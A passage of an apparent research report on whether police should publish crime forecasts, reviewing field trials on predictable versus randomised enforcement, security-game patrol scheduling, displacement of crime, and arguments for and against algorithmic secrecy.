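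Burglars who use published data to avoid the boxes where police predict crime could easily go unnoticed. Their burglaries would be on ordinary streets, where most burglaries happen anyway. A thief downloading a city's crime reports looks the same as someone thinking of buying a house. Detectives would probably find out only from a confession, an accomplice or a search of the burglar's computer, and they might not record the use of the data, because the charge would be burglary either way.

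Statistics would not reveal much either. Suppose a police division has 60 burglaries and vehicle crimes a week, three of them in forecast boxes. A crew responsible for one of those three gets the list and moves elsewhere, so the weekly average in the boxes falls to two. Such small numbers vary a lot by chance. An analyst would need about 20 weeks of records from before the move and 20 from after it to be reasonably sure that the average had fallen, and the fall could still have other causes.

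A researcher could check whether crime moved out of PredPol's boxes in 2020, when the forecasts were on an open server. But a shift by a single crew would be hard to detect, and the pandemic changed crime patterns at the same time.

### Drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

Better evidence comes from experiments in which the authorities varied how predictable they were. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at 223 police stations in Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. One of the researchers worked for the state's police.

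Each station's chief first ranked the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers. Some stations held every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, on the same day of the week where possible. Others moved the checkpoint among the three places on random days, following the researchers' rota. A third group held no checkpoints, for comparison. Checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for one to three months.

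Drivers had no access to the rota, and the researchers did not publicise the campaign, so drivers mostly found out about checkpoints by coming across them. Checkpoints were new to most drivers, since surveyors who visited the comparison stations on 925 nights saw police running one on only seven.

During the campaign and the 90 days after it, night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25% at all stations with checkpoints combined. At stations that rotated their checkpoints, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, although the figure for deaths is less certain. At stations with a fixed checkpoint, neither changed significantly. The paper's abstract attributes the 17% and 25% falls to rotation, but the main text gives them for both kinds of station together. The accident records do not show whether a driver was drunk, so the fall in accidents is only indirect evidence of less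 drunk driving.

The more often police checked the same fixed site, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there per night. Rotating checkpoints showed no such decline, even though two of their three sites were worse places to catch drunk drivers, and the gap between the two kinds of station widened over the weeks. Since accidents had not fallen significantly around the fixed sites, Banerjee and colleagues concluded that many drunk drivers there had changed roads instead of staying sober.

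### How quickly drivers changed their minds

To estimate the speed of learning, the researchers used a multi-armed bandit model, named after a gambler who has to find out by playing which of several slot machines pays best. Each night, a driver in the model chooses one of the three roads or stays at home. A driver who takes a road sees whether there is a checkpoint and revises the estimate for that road:

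estimated chance of a checkpoint = (a + checkpoints seen) / (a + b + nights driven on that road)

The numbers a and b represent what the driver believed at the start. The driver's first guess is a / (a + b), and it carries as much weight as a + b nights of experience. The driver starts counting nights once he or she knows that a campaign is under way.

On the second-best road, drivers initially put the chance of a checkpoint on a given night at about 12%, and they gave that guess as much weight as eight nights of driving experience. Here a is about 0.95 and b about 7.05, so one night with a checkpoint raises the estimate to 1.95/9, or 22%. On the best road, the first guess was 14.5%, but in the model that guess has the weight of almost zero nights, so a single checkpoint would persuade a driver that the police were there nearly every night. The estimate of that weight is very imprecise, but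 the arrests also fit the general finding that drivers learn quickly.

Drivers learned the pattern only roughly. In the week after the campaign, police were supposed to hold one last checkpoint at the second-best site in each area, but only 109 stations did. Where the earlier checkpoints had rotated, officers caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than at the comparison stations. Where the checkpoints had always been on the best road, officers caught 32% fewer, even though the campaign had held none on the second road. Drivers who had met the police on one road had apparently become wary of another. This wariness wore off in about 39 days. According to the model, some drivers went to the third road, where they thought police were unlikely to be.

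An accurate public list of checkpoints would have removed this useful confusion. Drivers near the fixed sites would have known that the second road had no checkpoint, and all drivers would have known when the campaign had ended. At the rotating stations, accidents stayed down for the 90 days after the last regular checkpoint, probably in part because drivers couldn't tell it was the last.

However, the model also suggests that better-informed drivers can make the police's job easier. In a simulation of how best to use 20 checkpoints in 120 days, the best campaign given what drivers believed at the time lasted 100 days, because it took that long to convince them that police were checking every road. If drivers had begun with correct beliefs about the campaign's intensity and length, the best campaign would have taken 20 days, with 90% of the checkpoints on the most popular road. This result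 concerns general knowledge of the campaign, not knowledge of where checkpoints will be on a given night.

A burglar would learn about forecast boxes much more slowly than these drivers learned about checkpoints. A checkpoint blocks the road for three hours, and anyone who drives that way sees it. If police make one 15-minute visit to a box in a 12-hour shift, a person who passes through at random moments will see them about once in 48 trips. The burglar also could not know that the software had sent the police there. Because burglars would learn so slowly on their own, a published list of boxes would help them more than a list of checkpoints would have helped a driver who used the same road every night.

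### Fish inspections in Chile

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a 2015 trial in which the national fisheries agency randomised its inspections of street markets. The vendors travel in groups called circuits, which set up in different neighbourhoods on fixed days of the week. The agency inspected 39 of the 106 circuits on a predictable schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at nine, and 44 on days that varied at random. It did not inspect the other 23. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

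Mystery shoppers, mostly women in their forties, visited stalls about 900 times and tried to buy hake. The share of stalls that would sell it fell by 36 percentage points over the month even in the comparison markets, so the table gives the additional fall:

| Inspections | Additional fall in stalls selling hake |
|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | 6 points (not statistically significant) |
| Unpredictable schedule | 19 points |
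| Twice a week | 7 points (not statistically significant) |
| Once a week | 16 points (borderline) |

The difference between the predictable and unpredictable schedules is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between one and two visits a week could be due to chance, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak had a reason to expect it. Vendors learn from each visit that more may follow, but they also learn how inspectors search. With enough visits, the second effect can outweigh the first.

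These vendors could observe much more than the drivers in Rajasthan. Inspectors came to the stall, so vendors knew the day, time and market of each inspection and saw where the inspectors looked. They used this knowledge to sell more hake in markets that inspectors had not visited and on weekdays when they had not come. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the trial because the agency chose which market in each circuit to inspect, partly for practical reasons.

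They also changed how they sold the fish. Some hid it in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed it had been frozen since August, before the ban began. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Many vendors told the mystery shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it, and after a fourth visit almost all were.

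News of the inspections seems to have spread to nearby markets. In uninspected markets within ten kilometres of an inspected one, 4% of vendors hid or froze hake, compared with none in markets further away. Banerjee and colleagues looked for signs that drivers in Rajasthan had warned one another about checkpoints. Such warnings might have caused a sharp drop in arrests in the days after a checkpoint, but they found none. Fish vendors may have more chance to share information than drivers because they see each other at work.

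Unpredictable visits probably have the same advantage in policing when prediction software selects the same boxes day after day. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that PredPol often recommended daily patrols in and around public housing. If officers had followed those recommendations at regular hours, residents could have learned the routine without any data, much as the vendors did.

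Hiding and freezing are less relevant to forecasts, because the vendors needed to know what an inspector would overlook, and a list of boxes doesn't show that. A smuggler who wants to know which trips the Border Patrol considers suspicious is more like the vendors.

### Does crime move away from hot spots?

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of hot-spot policing, most of them from the United States. Researchers reported a noteworthy fall in crime or disorder in 62 of the tests. The average effect was small, and smaller still in the randomised studies. Where researchers also measured crime in the surrounding area, it was more likely to fall than to rise, which is evidence against critics' long-standing argument that offenders simply go somewhere else.

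One reason may be that many crimes depend on the place. Braga and colleagues give the example of a drug market on a badly lit corner, beside an abandoned building where dealers can hide their stock and close to a main road that brings customers. A dealer who leaves that corner may not find another as good. They also draw on a theory that offenders weigh risks and rewards, but crudely, with little time and incomplete information.

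Banerjee and colleagues point out that criminals need to know the police's strategy to get around it. The offenders in these studies had to work out where the extra patrols were from what they saw or heard. If crime seldom moved partly because offenders lacked this information, publishing a list of tonight's boxes could make displacement more common than the review suggests. This is a good reason to withhold the current list, but a much weaker reason to withhold the general method or last year's boxes, which would not show offenders where patrols are heaviest now.

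Displacement also depends on the type of crime. In Bogotá, researchers increased patrols on randomly chosen streets. Banerjee and colleagues summarise the results as suggestive evidence that property crime moved to other streets, with little sign that violent crime did. A thief can usually find another car to break into, but someone attacking a particular rival has to go where the rival is. The property crime result is more relevant to PredPol, whose forecasts in Los Angeles covered burglary and vehicle crime.

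Forecast-led patrols may also be too light to make offenders go elsewhere. In the Philadelphia experiment described earlier, which used HunchLab's forecasts to choose patrol areas, property crime was lower where police used marked cars, but CrimeSolutions rates the experiment "No Effects." Jabri's study of PredPol boxes in another city found a substantial reduction in crime and no sign that it had moved to nearby areas. Displacement can be a serious problem only where patrols are heavy enough that offenders want to avoid them.

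### How organised groups watch the police

Some criminal groups work hard to find out what the police are doing. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* of widespread surveillance technology (2025) includes a case from 2018, when the FBI was investigating the drug cartel of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. The Star's *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025) identifies it as the Sinaloa cartel.

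A person connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that it had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out those who might interest the cartel, including an FBI assistant legal attaché posted there. The hacker used the attaché's mobile number to obtain call records and the phone's location. According to the FBI, the hacker also got into the city's camera system to follow the attaché and identify the people the attaché met. The FBI agent on the case said that the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and witnesses.

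The public version of the audit has many redactions and does not explain how the hacker got the phone data. The account also depends heavily on what one cartel contact and one agent told others. But the methods it describes are simple, and another case in the audit involved even less technology. The leader of an organised crime family suspected an employee of being an FBI informant and searched the call logs on the employee's phone for numbers that might belong to law enforcement.

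The two groups used direct observation, cameras and phone records because they wanted to find particular people. They didn't need a model of police behaviour, and crime forecasts don't name informants. The cases show that some offenders have the money and patience to rebuild a forecast, but a group that can already track an officer's phone has little reason to do so.

The cartel case is therefore most relevant to the live data police hold on themselves, such as the location of each patrol car. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General warned in 2022 that the FBI's response to this kind of tracking was "disjointed and inconsistent", and in 2025 it still wanted a clearer plan, a definite line of authority for handling incidents, and more advanced training for agents. A local police department with a vehicle-tracking system faces a similar problem on a smaller scale, whether or not it publishes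 crime data.

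## Can randomised patrols make knowledge of the model useless?

In a randomised patrol plan, the police set the probability of patrolling each place, then draw each day's patrols at random. In the Rajasthan and Chile trials, unpredictable enforcement worked better than a fixed schedule. Police can use game theory, the mathematics of opponents who respond to each other, to choose probabilities that leave an offender as little to gain as possible, even if the offender knows them. This works only if each day's draw stays secret, and most of the evidence for the method comes from calculations and simulations.

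### Two places and one patrol

In a Stackelberg security game, the police first commit to a probability of guarding each place. The offender learns these probabilities, perhaps by watching for several weeks, and picks the target with the highest expected gain. The police choose their probabilities knowing that the offender will do this.

Suppose there is one patrol and two places. The first place is worth 3 to an offender and the second is worth 1, but the offender gains nothing at the patrolled place. If the police guard the first place with probability p, it is worth 3 × (1 − p) on average. The second place is unguarded whenever the patrol is at the first, so it is worth p on average. The two places are worth the same to the offender when p is 0.75.

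| Police plan | Offender's best choice | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard the first place | The second place | 1 |
| Guard each place half the time | The first place | 1.5 |
| Guard the first place 75% of the time | Either place | 0.75 |
| The same 75% plan, but the offender learns each day's draw | Whichever place is empty | 1.5 |

The 75% plan is the best the police can do against an offender who knows the plan. Choosing between the two places with a fair coin is worse than always guarding the first, so the probabilities have to reflect what each place is worth.

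The department could post the 75% figure on its website without helping the offender, but it has to keep each day's draw secret. An offender who learns the draw gains 1 on the three days in four when the patrol is at the first place and 3 on the other day, an average of 1.5 a day. If the department cannot keep the draw secret, it would do better to always guard the first place. A repeating rota of three days at the first place and one at the second has the same weakness once someone works out the pattern.

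### Checkpoints and dogs at Los Angeles airport

The best-known use of a security game is ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes). Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using it in August 2007 to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and that November to assign dog units to its eight terminals. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), they had previously set up one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order. Anyone who noted the order could have predicted the next checkpoint.

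In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues explain how the software works. Police experts estimate how likely each type of attacker is, such as a well-financed terrorist or an amateur, and what an attack on each target would be worth to that type. The software then calculates the best probabilities and draws a schedule from them. In one example, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, A, B and C, and C matters much less than the others. The software might choose A and B 70% of the time, and each of the other two pairs 15%. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, but the software warns them if this conflicts with the probabilities.

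Three dog units on ARMOR's weighted schedule scored higher than six that went to terminals at random with equal probability. The scores came from the same model and estimates that ARMOR used to choose its schedule, so the comparison shows only that the weights matter if the estimates are right.

The designers also tested the schedules on people. Volunteers tried to steal pirates' treasure in a game and earned more if they did better. Some knew exactly how likely the pirates were to guard each place, and others knew nothing about it. In every version of the game, ARMOR's schedules beat schedules that guarded every place with equal probability, often by a wide margin. This is better evidence than the model's own scores, although the volunteers were not criminals.

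Evidence from the airport itself is limited. In January 2009, officers at the checkpoints found firearms in seven stops, including 22 guns in one, and made five arrests. Taylor and colleagues, who included some of ARMOR's designers, called these figures encouraging but not conclusive. They had no count from before ARMOR to compare them with, nobody knew how many weapons had got through, and nobody had measured deterrence. A larger budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints a day instead of one, which could have increased finds even without randomisation.

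The airport did not hide the system, and local television, the Los Angeles Times and Newsweek covered it. Taylor and colleagues reported that experts saw the publicity as a benefit because it might deter attackers. They argued that knowing about the system does not make it less effective, since ARMOR already assumes an attacker who has studied the patrols. The police did keep some inputs secret, including the number of attacker types in the model.

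### Offenders who watch before they act

Someone who has to learn the probabilities by watching can easily get them wrong. Pita and colleagues listed how often the airport police used each of five checkpoints in one time slot over two weeks. The police never used the fourth checkpoint in the first week, but it accounted for 14% of checkpoint use in the second. An attacker who watched only the first week might have concluded that the road with the fourth checkpoint was safe.

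Police could try to exploit such mistakes with a plan designed for an offender who has seen only a few patrols. In *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) proved that this gains little over a plan that assumes the offender knows everything, provided that the offender has made enough observations and the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

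In the two-place example, suppose the offender watches for two days and assumes the patrol always divides its time as it did on those days. If the patrol is at the first place both days, he attacks the second. Otherwise he attacks the first. The best plan against him is to guard the first place 81% of the time, which lowers his average gain from 0.75 to 0.73. But if he knows the real probabilities, he attacks the second place and gains 0.81 on average. The plan therefore lowers his average gain by 0.02 if the police are right about him and raises it by 0.06 if they are wrong.

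Their general guarantee is looser. For m patrols that can each cover d places, and an offender who has made k observations, the special plan can beat the standard one by at most:

2 × √(ln(mdk + 1) / k) + 2 / (mdk + 1)

The scale runs from −1 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If police guard 20 boxes at once, the limit is 0.55 after 100 observations and 0.20 after 1,000. These limits are worst cases and do not depend on how many places the police have to protect.

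*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025), a study of a related security game, gives a practical reason to assume that the attacker is well informed. Police who overestimate what the attacker knows may use their patrols less efficiently, but the damage stays within what they planned for, whereas underestimating that knowledge can lead to much worse damage. However, *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) points out that many attackers do little surveillance and that some patrols, such as plainclothes officers, are hard to observe.

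Real crimes are not exactly zero-sum. A stolen laptop may be worth $200 to a burglar and far more to its owner. Blum and colleagues' guarantee does not extend to games that aren't zero-sum, because they constructed one in which the special plan keeps a large advantage even after many observations.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues found a more reassuring result, which does not require a zero-sum game, in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014). The police's best plan against an attacker who knows the patrol probabilities is also a best plan against one who cannot observe them and has to reason about what the police will do. This holds if any patrol that can cover a group of places can also cover just some of them, which is probably true of forecast boxes because officers can skip one. It can fail if an attacker hits several targets at once, as a large burglary crew might.

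Openness can even help the police when the game is not zero-sum. Pita and colleagues give an abstract example in which one side scores 2 if both sides choose at the same time, but 3.5 if it first commits to choosing between its two options with equal probability and the opponent knows this. Knowing the plan, the opponent makes a choice that suits the first side better.

### What one patrol car reveals about the others

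Even if the draw is secret, an offender may see part of the result. Suppose police have two cars and four boxes, A to D, and want a car in each box half the time. They could toss a coin and send the cars either to A and B or to C and D. A lookout who saw a car in A would know that C and D had no car.

The police could instead choose among all six pairs of boxes with equal probability. Each box would still get a car half the time. But after seeing a car in A, the lookout would know only that the chance of a car in C had fallen from one in two to one in three.

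Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, proved that police who always use all their patrols cannot avoid leaking some information, because seeing whether one place has a patrol always reveals something about the others. In the paper's example, two rangers protect four areas of a park with only three possible schedules. A poacher who watches one area in the morning can always find an unguarded area that afternoon.

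Their remedy is to choose the plan with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, from the many that give every box the required probability. Entropy equals −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible schedule and Σ means adding up over all of them. With logarithms to base 2, the coin toss between two pairs has an entropy of 1 bit, and the equal choice among six pairs has about 2.6 bits.

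In simulated air marshal schedules covering 100 flights, a standard algorithm used an average of 53 different combinations of flights, while the maximum-entropy method produced a new combination almost every time in 100,000 draws. In another simulation, with two patrols and nine areas, an attacker who could see six of the areas at the start gained little more than one who saw none, because the patrols had time to move before the attack and their first positions were a poor guide to where they ended up. These results come only from simulated games with randomly chosen values. Software based on the method was being tested for US air marshals, but the paper does not report any results from real flights.

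If the police know which place an offender is watching, they can do better still. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with four places and two patrols, in which the police score 0 on average if nothing leaks. If the attacker can see whether one particular place is guarded, the score falls to −1.33 when the police switch between only two pairs of places, and to −0.89 when they mix all six pairs. The best plan always keeps a patrol at the watched place, so the attacker learns nothing by looking, and it scores −0.33.

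Patrol plans designed for one leak require the police to be right about which place the attacker is watching. In the 2017 simulations, these plans did better than maximum entropy only when the police knew exactly where the leak was. An offender could also mislead the police by pretending to watch a place he did not care about.

### Intruders that learn and organisers that adapt

More recent work tests patrols against opponents who adapt. In *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025) built a simulated intruder that watches a team of patrol robots and trains a neural network to predict when a place will stay empty for the 30 to 180 seconds an attack needs. The intruder starts with no knowledge of the robots' method and has between five minutes and an hour.

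They tested it against three established patrol methods and one in which each robot picks its next stop at random from the neighbouring places. The table shows how often different intruders succeeded, averaged over buildings, team sizes and time limits.

| Patrol method | Intruder who guesses | Intruder who strikes as soon as a robot leaves | Intruder who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots share out places by auction | 42% | 57% | 64% |
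| Robots predict which places have waited longest | 52% | 42% | 66% |
| Robots learn from their own patrols | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Robots choose the next stop at random | 60% | 25% | 74% |

Random movement did well against the intruder who strikes as soon as a robot leaves, because the robot might turn straight back. But it did worse than the other methods against the learning intruder, and even an intruder who guessed succeeded more often against it. Robots that moved at random sometimes left large areas unvisited for a long time. Ward and colleagues concluded that patrols need good coverage, even if that makes them somewhat more predictable.

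They also recorded three real robots moving at random around an office. After watching for 20 minutes, the learning intruder found a 90-second gap 84% of the time, compared with 72% for guessing. The intruder was simulated and knew every robot's position at every moment, which a burglar would not. The random method also gave no extra weight to important places, so the study is a warning about careless randomisation and does not test a plan like ARMOR's.

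*Understanding Police Force Resource Allocation using Adversarial Optimal Transport with Incomplete Information* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2024) models an organised criminal group that responds to police deployment. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving resources efficiently from one set of places to another, here from police stations to neighbourhoods. The police want to send officers where crime seems highest, but an entropy term rewards them for spreading officers out.

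Their example has two stations, with 3 and 4 units of police, and three neighbourhoods. Without the entropy term, each station sends everyone to one neighbourhood, so the three get 0, 3 and 4 units. With the term at the strength they chose, they get about 1.2, 2.8 and 2.4. About half a unit is not sent out, because beyond a certain point the term penalises sending more officers anywhere.

In this model, the criminal group draws more officers to a neighbourhood by distorting the data to make crime there look higher. It does not need to reconstruct the forecast. The entropy term produces a fixed division of officers and randomises nothing, so if the plan leaked, it would be as predictable as any other fixed plan. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its only results are calculations for this small invented network.

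### What randomness costs

Under the 75% plan, the patrol spends a quarter of its time at the less valuable place, which is sensible if the offender studies the police. But a burglar who goes to the more valuable place out of habit gains 0.75 on average under this plan, whereas he would gain nothing if the patrol were always there.

Most burglars probably do not study forecasts, so this loss could be large. With the values in the example, always guarding the first place gives offenders a lower average gain than randomising does, unless more than three-quarters of them know the plan and respond to it. An airport worried about a single catastrophic attack has good reason to plan for the best-informed attacker. A police department trying to reduce the total number of burglaries has less reason to do so, although publishing a fixed plan would increase the number of offenders who could respond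 to it.

Scheduling is also difficult. The largest game at the Los Angeles airport had 784 possible assignments of dog units for eight terminals. No efficient method is known for finding the exact maximum-entropy schedule for moving patrols in general, although Xu and colleagues found fast methods for small numbers of patrols and for air marshals on round trips. Officers have to accept the schedule too. At the airport, they disliked early versions that planned the dog patrols in great detail and preferred ones that left them room to respond to events.

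The plan also depends on what the police think offenders want. Suppose the second place is worth 2 to the offender instead of 1. The 75% plan gives him 1.5, twice what the police expected. If they had known the true value, they would have guarded the first place 60% of the time and limited him to 1.2. Crime records show where offenders have gone, but not necessarily where they would go if patrols changed.

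In *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia designed an algorithm that learns attackers' priorities, without any initial estimates of them, by varying the patrols and observing where attackers strike. A police department using this algorithm would need real crimes to learn from.

Offenders may also misjudge the odds. Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, planned police patrol hours against offenders who exaggerate small probabilities, as psychologists have found people often do. With the settings in their worked example, an offender would treat a 2.8% chance as about 10%. The best plan against such a person can differ from the best one against someone who judges probabilities accurately. They tested their method in simulations based on real-world data, but not on actual patrols.

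### Adding chance to a top-20 list

A department that uses a list of 20 forecast boxes could randomise the list fairly simply. Before each shift, the software would rank the top 40 boxes, then draw 15 at random from the first 20 and five from the next 20, which allows about 240 million possible lists. Seeing a patrol in one top-20 box would barely help an offender, because it would lower the chance that any other top-20 box was on the list only from 75% to 74%.

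Suppose the first 20 boxes average 0.05 crimes per shift and the next 20 average 0.03. As in the earlier example of a five-minute break-in, officers visit each selected box once per 12-hour shift for 15 minutes and spend one minute on other streets.

| | Fixed top 20 | Random draw from 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes expected in the selected boxes per shift | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Chance of overlapping a patrol in a box ranked 1–20 | 2.8% | 2.3% |
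| Chance in a box ranked 21–40 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Chance on any other street | 0.8% | 0.8% |

With the fixed list, a burglar could move to the box ranked 21st, where the targets are probably almost as good, and reduce the chance of meeting a patrol to 0.8%. With the random draw, he would have to leave all 40 boxes to get the same reduction. The draw therefore makes knowing the ranking less valuable, but it would still help him a little. The police could do better by adjusting the probability for each box to match its value to offenders, as ARMOR does for roads and terminals.

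A leak of the night's draw would be worse than a leak of the fixed list. Five of the 20 highest-risk boxes would be off the list that night, and a burglar who knew which five could burgle some of the best targets and still face only the 0.8% chance. The department would therefore need to make the draw shortly before the shift and limit who could see it.

The time of each visit should be random too. If officers always went to the boxes at the start of the shift, an offender could wait until they had finished. The police could also prevent long gaps by adding any top-20 box that had been left out of patrols for two shifts in a row. Without this rule, a box that stayed in the top 20 would have a 1 in 64 chance of not being visited in any given three consecutive shifts.

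Randomisation can only help if officers patrol the places drawn. In Plainfield, officers rarely if ever used the forecast, so randomising it would have made almost no difference to a burglar.

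## Does keeping the method secret protect the public?

Keeping tonight's patrol locations secret can protect the public, because offenders who know them can go somewhere else. Keeping the method secret usually protects the public much less, because offenders cannot change many of the factors a model uses. Secrecy also means a method can be wrong for years without anyone outside the police noticing. The main exception is a simple rule that people can easily avoid triggering, such as one that flags certain driving routes.

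### The case for secrecy

In 2006 the law professor William Stuntz called law enforcement "a game of cat and mouse" in which the government moves, criminals respond and the government adapts. He thought most criminals were not bright enough to play it well, but that the most dangerous terrorists would use any information they had. He thought it "deeply crazy" to debate police tactics in public while terrorists listened. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) quotes Stuntz and several other defenders of secrecy, then argues against them.

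Joshua Kroll and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the process for choosing which tax returns to audit, or which air passengers to search, "may need to be partly opaque". Tal Zarsky explained how openness could increase crime. If the US tax authority published its criteria for choosing whom to audit, people who did not meet them would know they could cheat safely. Publishing a list of forecast boxes carries the same risk, because it also shows which streets are not on the list.

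Police agencies have made the same argument about their tools and records. The head of the FBI's tracking technology unit said in an affidavit that discussing its phone-tracking devices in court could help suspects develop countermeasures. In a lawsuit, New York's police resisted handing over data on street stops, saying it would reveal where and how often officers stopped people.

In 2018 Jane Bambauer and Zarsky sorted the ways of gaming an algorithm into four types. Cofone and Strandburg illustrate most of them with a drug ring whose couriers know that buying a plane ticket in cash at the last minute attracts suspicion:

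- Avoidance means staying out of the system's reach, as a drunk driver does by taking a road without a checkpoint.
- Altered conduct means changing what the system measures. A courier buys the ticket two weeks early with a credit card and still carries the drugs.
- Obfuscation means creating false alarms. The ring sends many people who fit the profile but carry nothing, so that officers waste time on them.
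- Altered input means falsifying the record. A courier hacks into the airline's computers and changes the purchase date.

Cofone and Strandburg think that obfuscation and altered input would usually be impractical or cost too much, so they concentrate on the other two.

### When can people game a published rule?

They argue that publishing a rule leads to harmful gaming only under three conditions. One is that the rule relies on a loose proxy. A proxy is something the decision-maker observes in place of what it really wants to know. An employer who screens programmers by the computer magazines they read is much easier to fool than one who looks at their grades in software engineering, because the main way to get good grades is to learn the subject.

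The person must also gain more from changing the proxy than he loses by it. A courier who buys tickets early may lose business that depends on short notice. If a model combines many features, he may have to change several, and without the weights he can't tell which changes would be enough.

Finally, the change in behavior must make the decision worse. A defendant who learns that having a job lowers his risk score might get one, which would probably lower his real risk too. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies a similar benefit in hiring. If an employer publishes its criteria and everyone fakes the ones that are easy to fake, candidates can stand out only by doing something that makes them better at the job.

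Here is how the conditions apply to four features of police systems:

| Feature | Loose proxy? | Cheap to change? | Would the change make the decision worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | No | Does not arise |
| Past arrests | Partly | No, though a person can avoid new ones | Not if he stops offending; yes if he only gets better at escaping arrest |
| Driving route | Yes | Often | Yes for a smuggler, no for an innocent driver |
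| Location of a burglary | Varies | Usually | Depends on whether the burglar moves or gives up |

Age explained most of the variation in Chicago's risk scores, so publishing its weight gave offenders almost nothing to exploit. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a rule about driving routes, because a smuggler who knew the rule could take another road with the same cargo, though the detour might take longer and pass other cameras. But an innocent driver could also use the rule to avoid a pointless search, which would correct an error.

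Cofone and Strandburg conclude that agencies should decide separately whether to publish each part of a system. They would generally publish what the system predicts, because the people it scores cannot change that. Agencies can often publish their data sources and the list of features, and withhold the weights if gaming is a real danger. Canadian banks publish the measures they use to assess mortgage risk. Cofone and Strandburg see no gaming there, because applicants cannot easily fake income, employment or savings.

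### Why burglary forecasts are different

These conditions fit PredPol poorly because they concern people who want a better decision about themselves. PredPol scored squares on a map, and a burglar could avoid a high-scoring square without changing anything about himself.

A tight proxy offers little protection here. A box may predict burglaries very well until burglars see the list and go elsewhere. Cofone and Strandburg mention a similar case in a footnote as an exception to their general rule, but it could be the norm for forecasts of places. In their example, a gang's meeting place may be a reliable sign of drug dealing until the gang learns that police are watching it and moves.

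It is also unclear what would count as a worse decision. If a burglar sees the list and stays at home, the forecast for that box is wrong, but the public is better off. If he breaks into a house two miles away instead, the forecast is equally wrong, and another household has been burgled. We therefore can't tell deterrence from displacement by the forecast's accuracy, and that difference is what matters to the public.

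Publishing tonight's prediction boxes is riskier for burglary than for street dealing, because burglars can usually move more easily than street dealers.

### When people have to guess the rule

Machine-learning researchers call the study of how people adapt to decision rules "strategic classification". In the standard version, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, a decision-maker publishes a rule and people then change their details, with some effort or expense, to pass. Hardt and colleagues wrote that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because a rule may leak or outsiders may work it out from the decisions.

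Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, examined what happens if the decision-maker hides the rule anyway. They measured the effect with what they call the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when people must guess the rule − error rate when they know it

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, every score is equally common, and only people with a true score of 50 or more would repay. Anyone can add up to 10 points by moving money between accounts, so the bank sets the pass mark at 60. If it publishes the mark, everyone who would repay can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no errors.

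If the bank hides its mark of 60, applicants might guess that it is 58. Those with scores between 50 and 58 raise them only to 58, and those between 58 and 60 think they have already passed. The bank rejects them all, although they would have repaid. The guess was only two points too low, but the price of opacity is 10 percentage points. If applicants had guessed 62, it would have been two percentage points, because only those between 50 and 52 would have wrongly given up.

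Ghalme and colleagues ran simulations with about 20,000 real loan records. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. The result assumes that the lender designs its rule for people who know it, then hides it without allowing for wrong guesses. It also assumes that all applicants want to pass and find the same changes to their applications equally hard to make, and that the lender knows how hard those changes are. Secrecy can also reduce errors.

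The bank in the example misjudges only honest applicants who would have adjusted if they had known how. Few innocent people adjust their lives to a police score, so secrecy probably causes fewer such errors in policing.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a decision-maker who keeps changing the rule while people respond to a weighted average of past rules. In the worst case, hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules, or by about ten if γ is 0.9. But Shao, Xie and Yang assume that some fixed rule would make no mistakes, and that the decision-maker learns the right answer after every decision. The second assumption does not hold for the Border Patrol, which does not learn whether a driver it ignored was carrying drugs.

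### Publishing part of the rule

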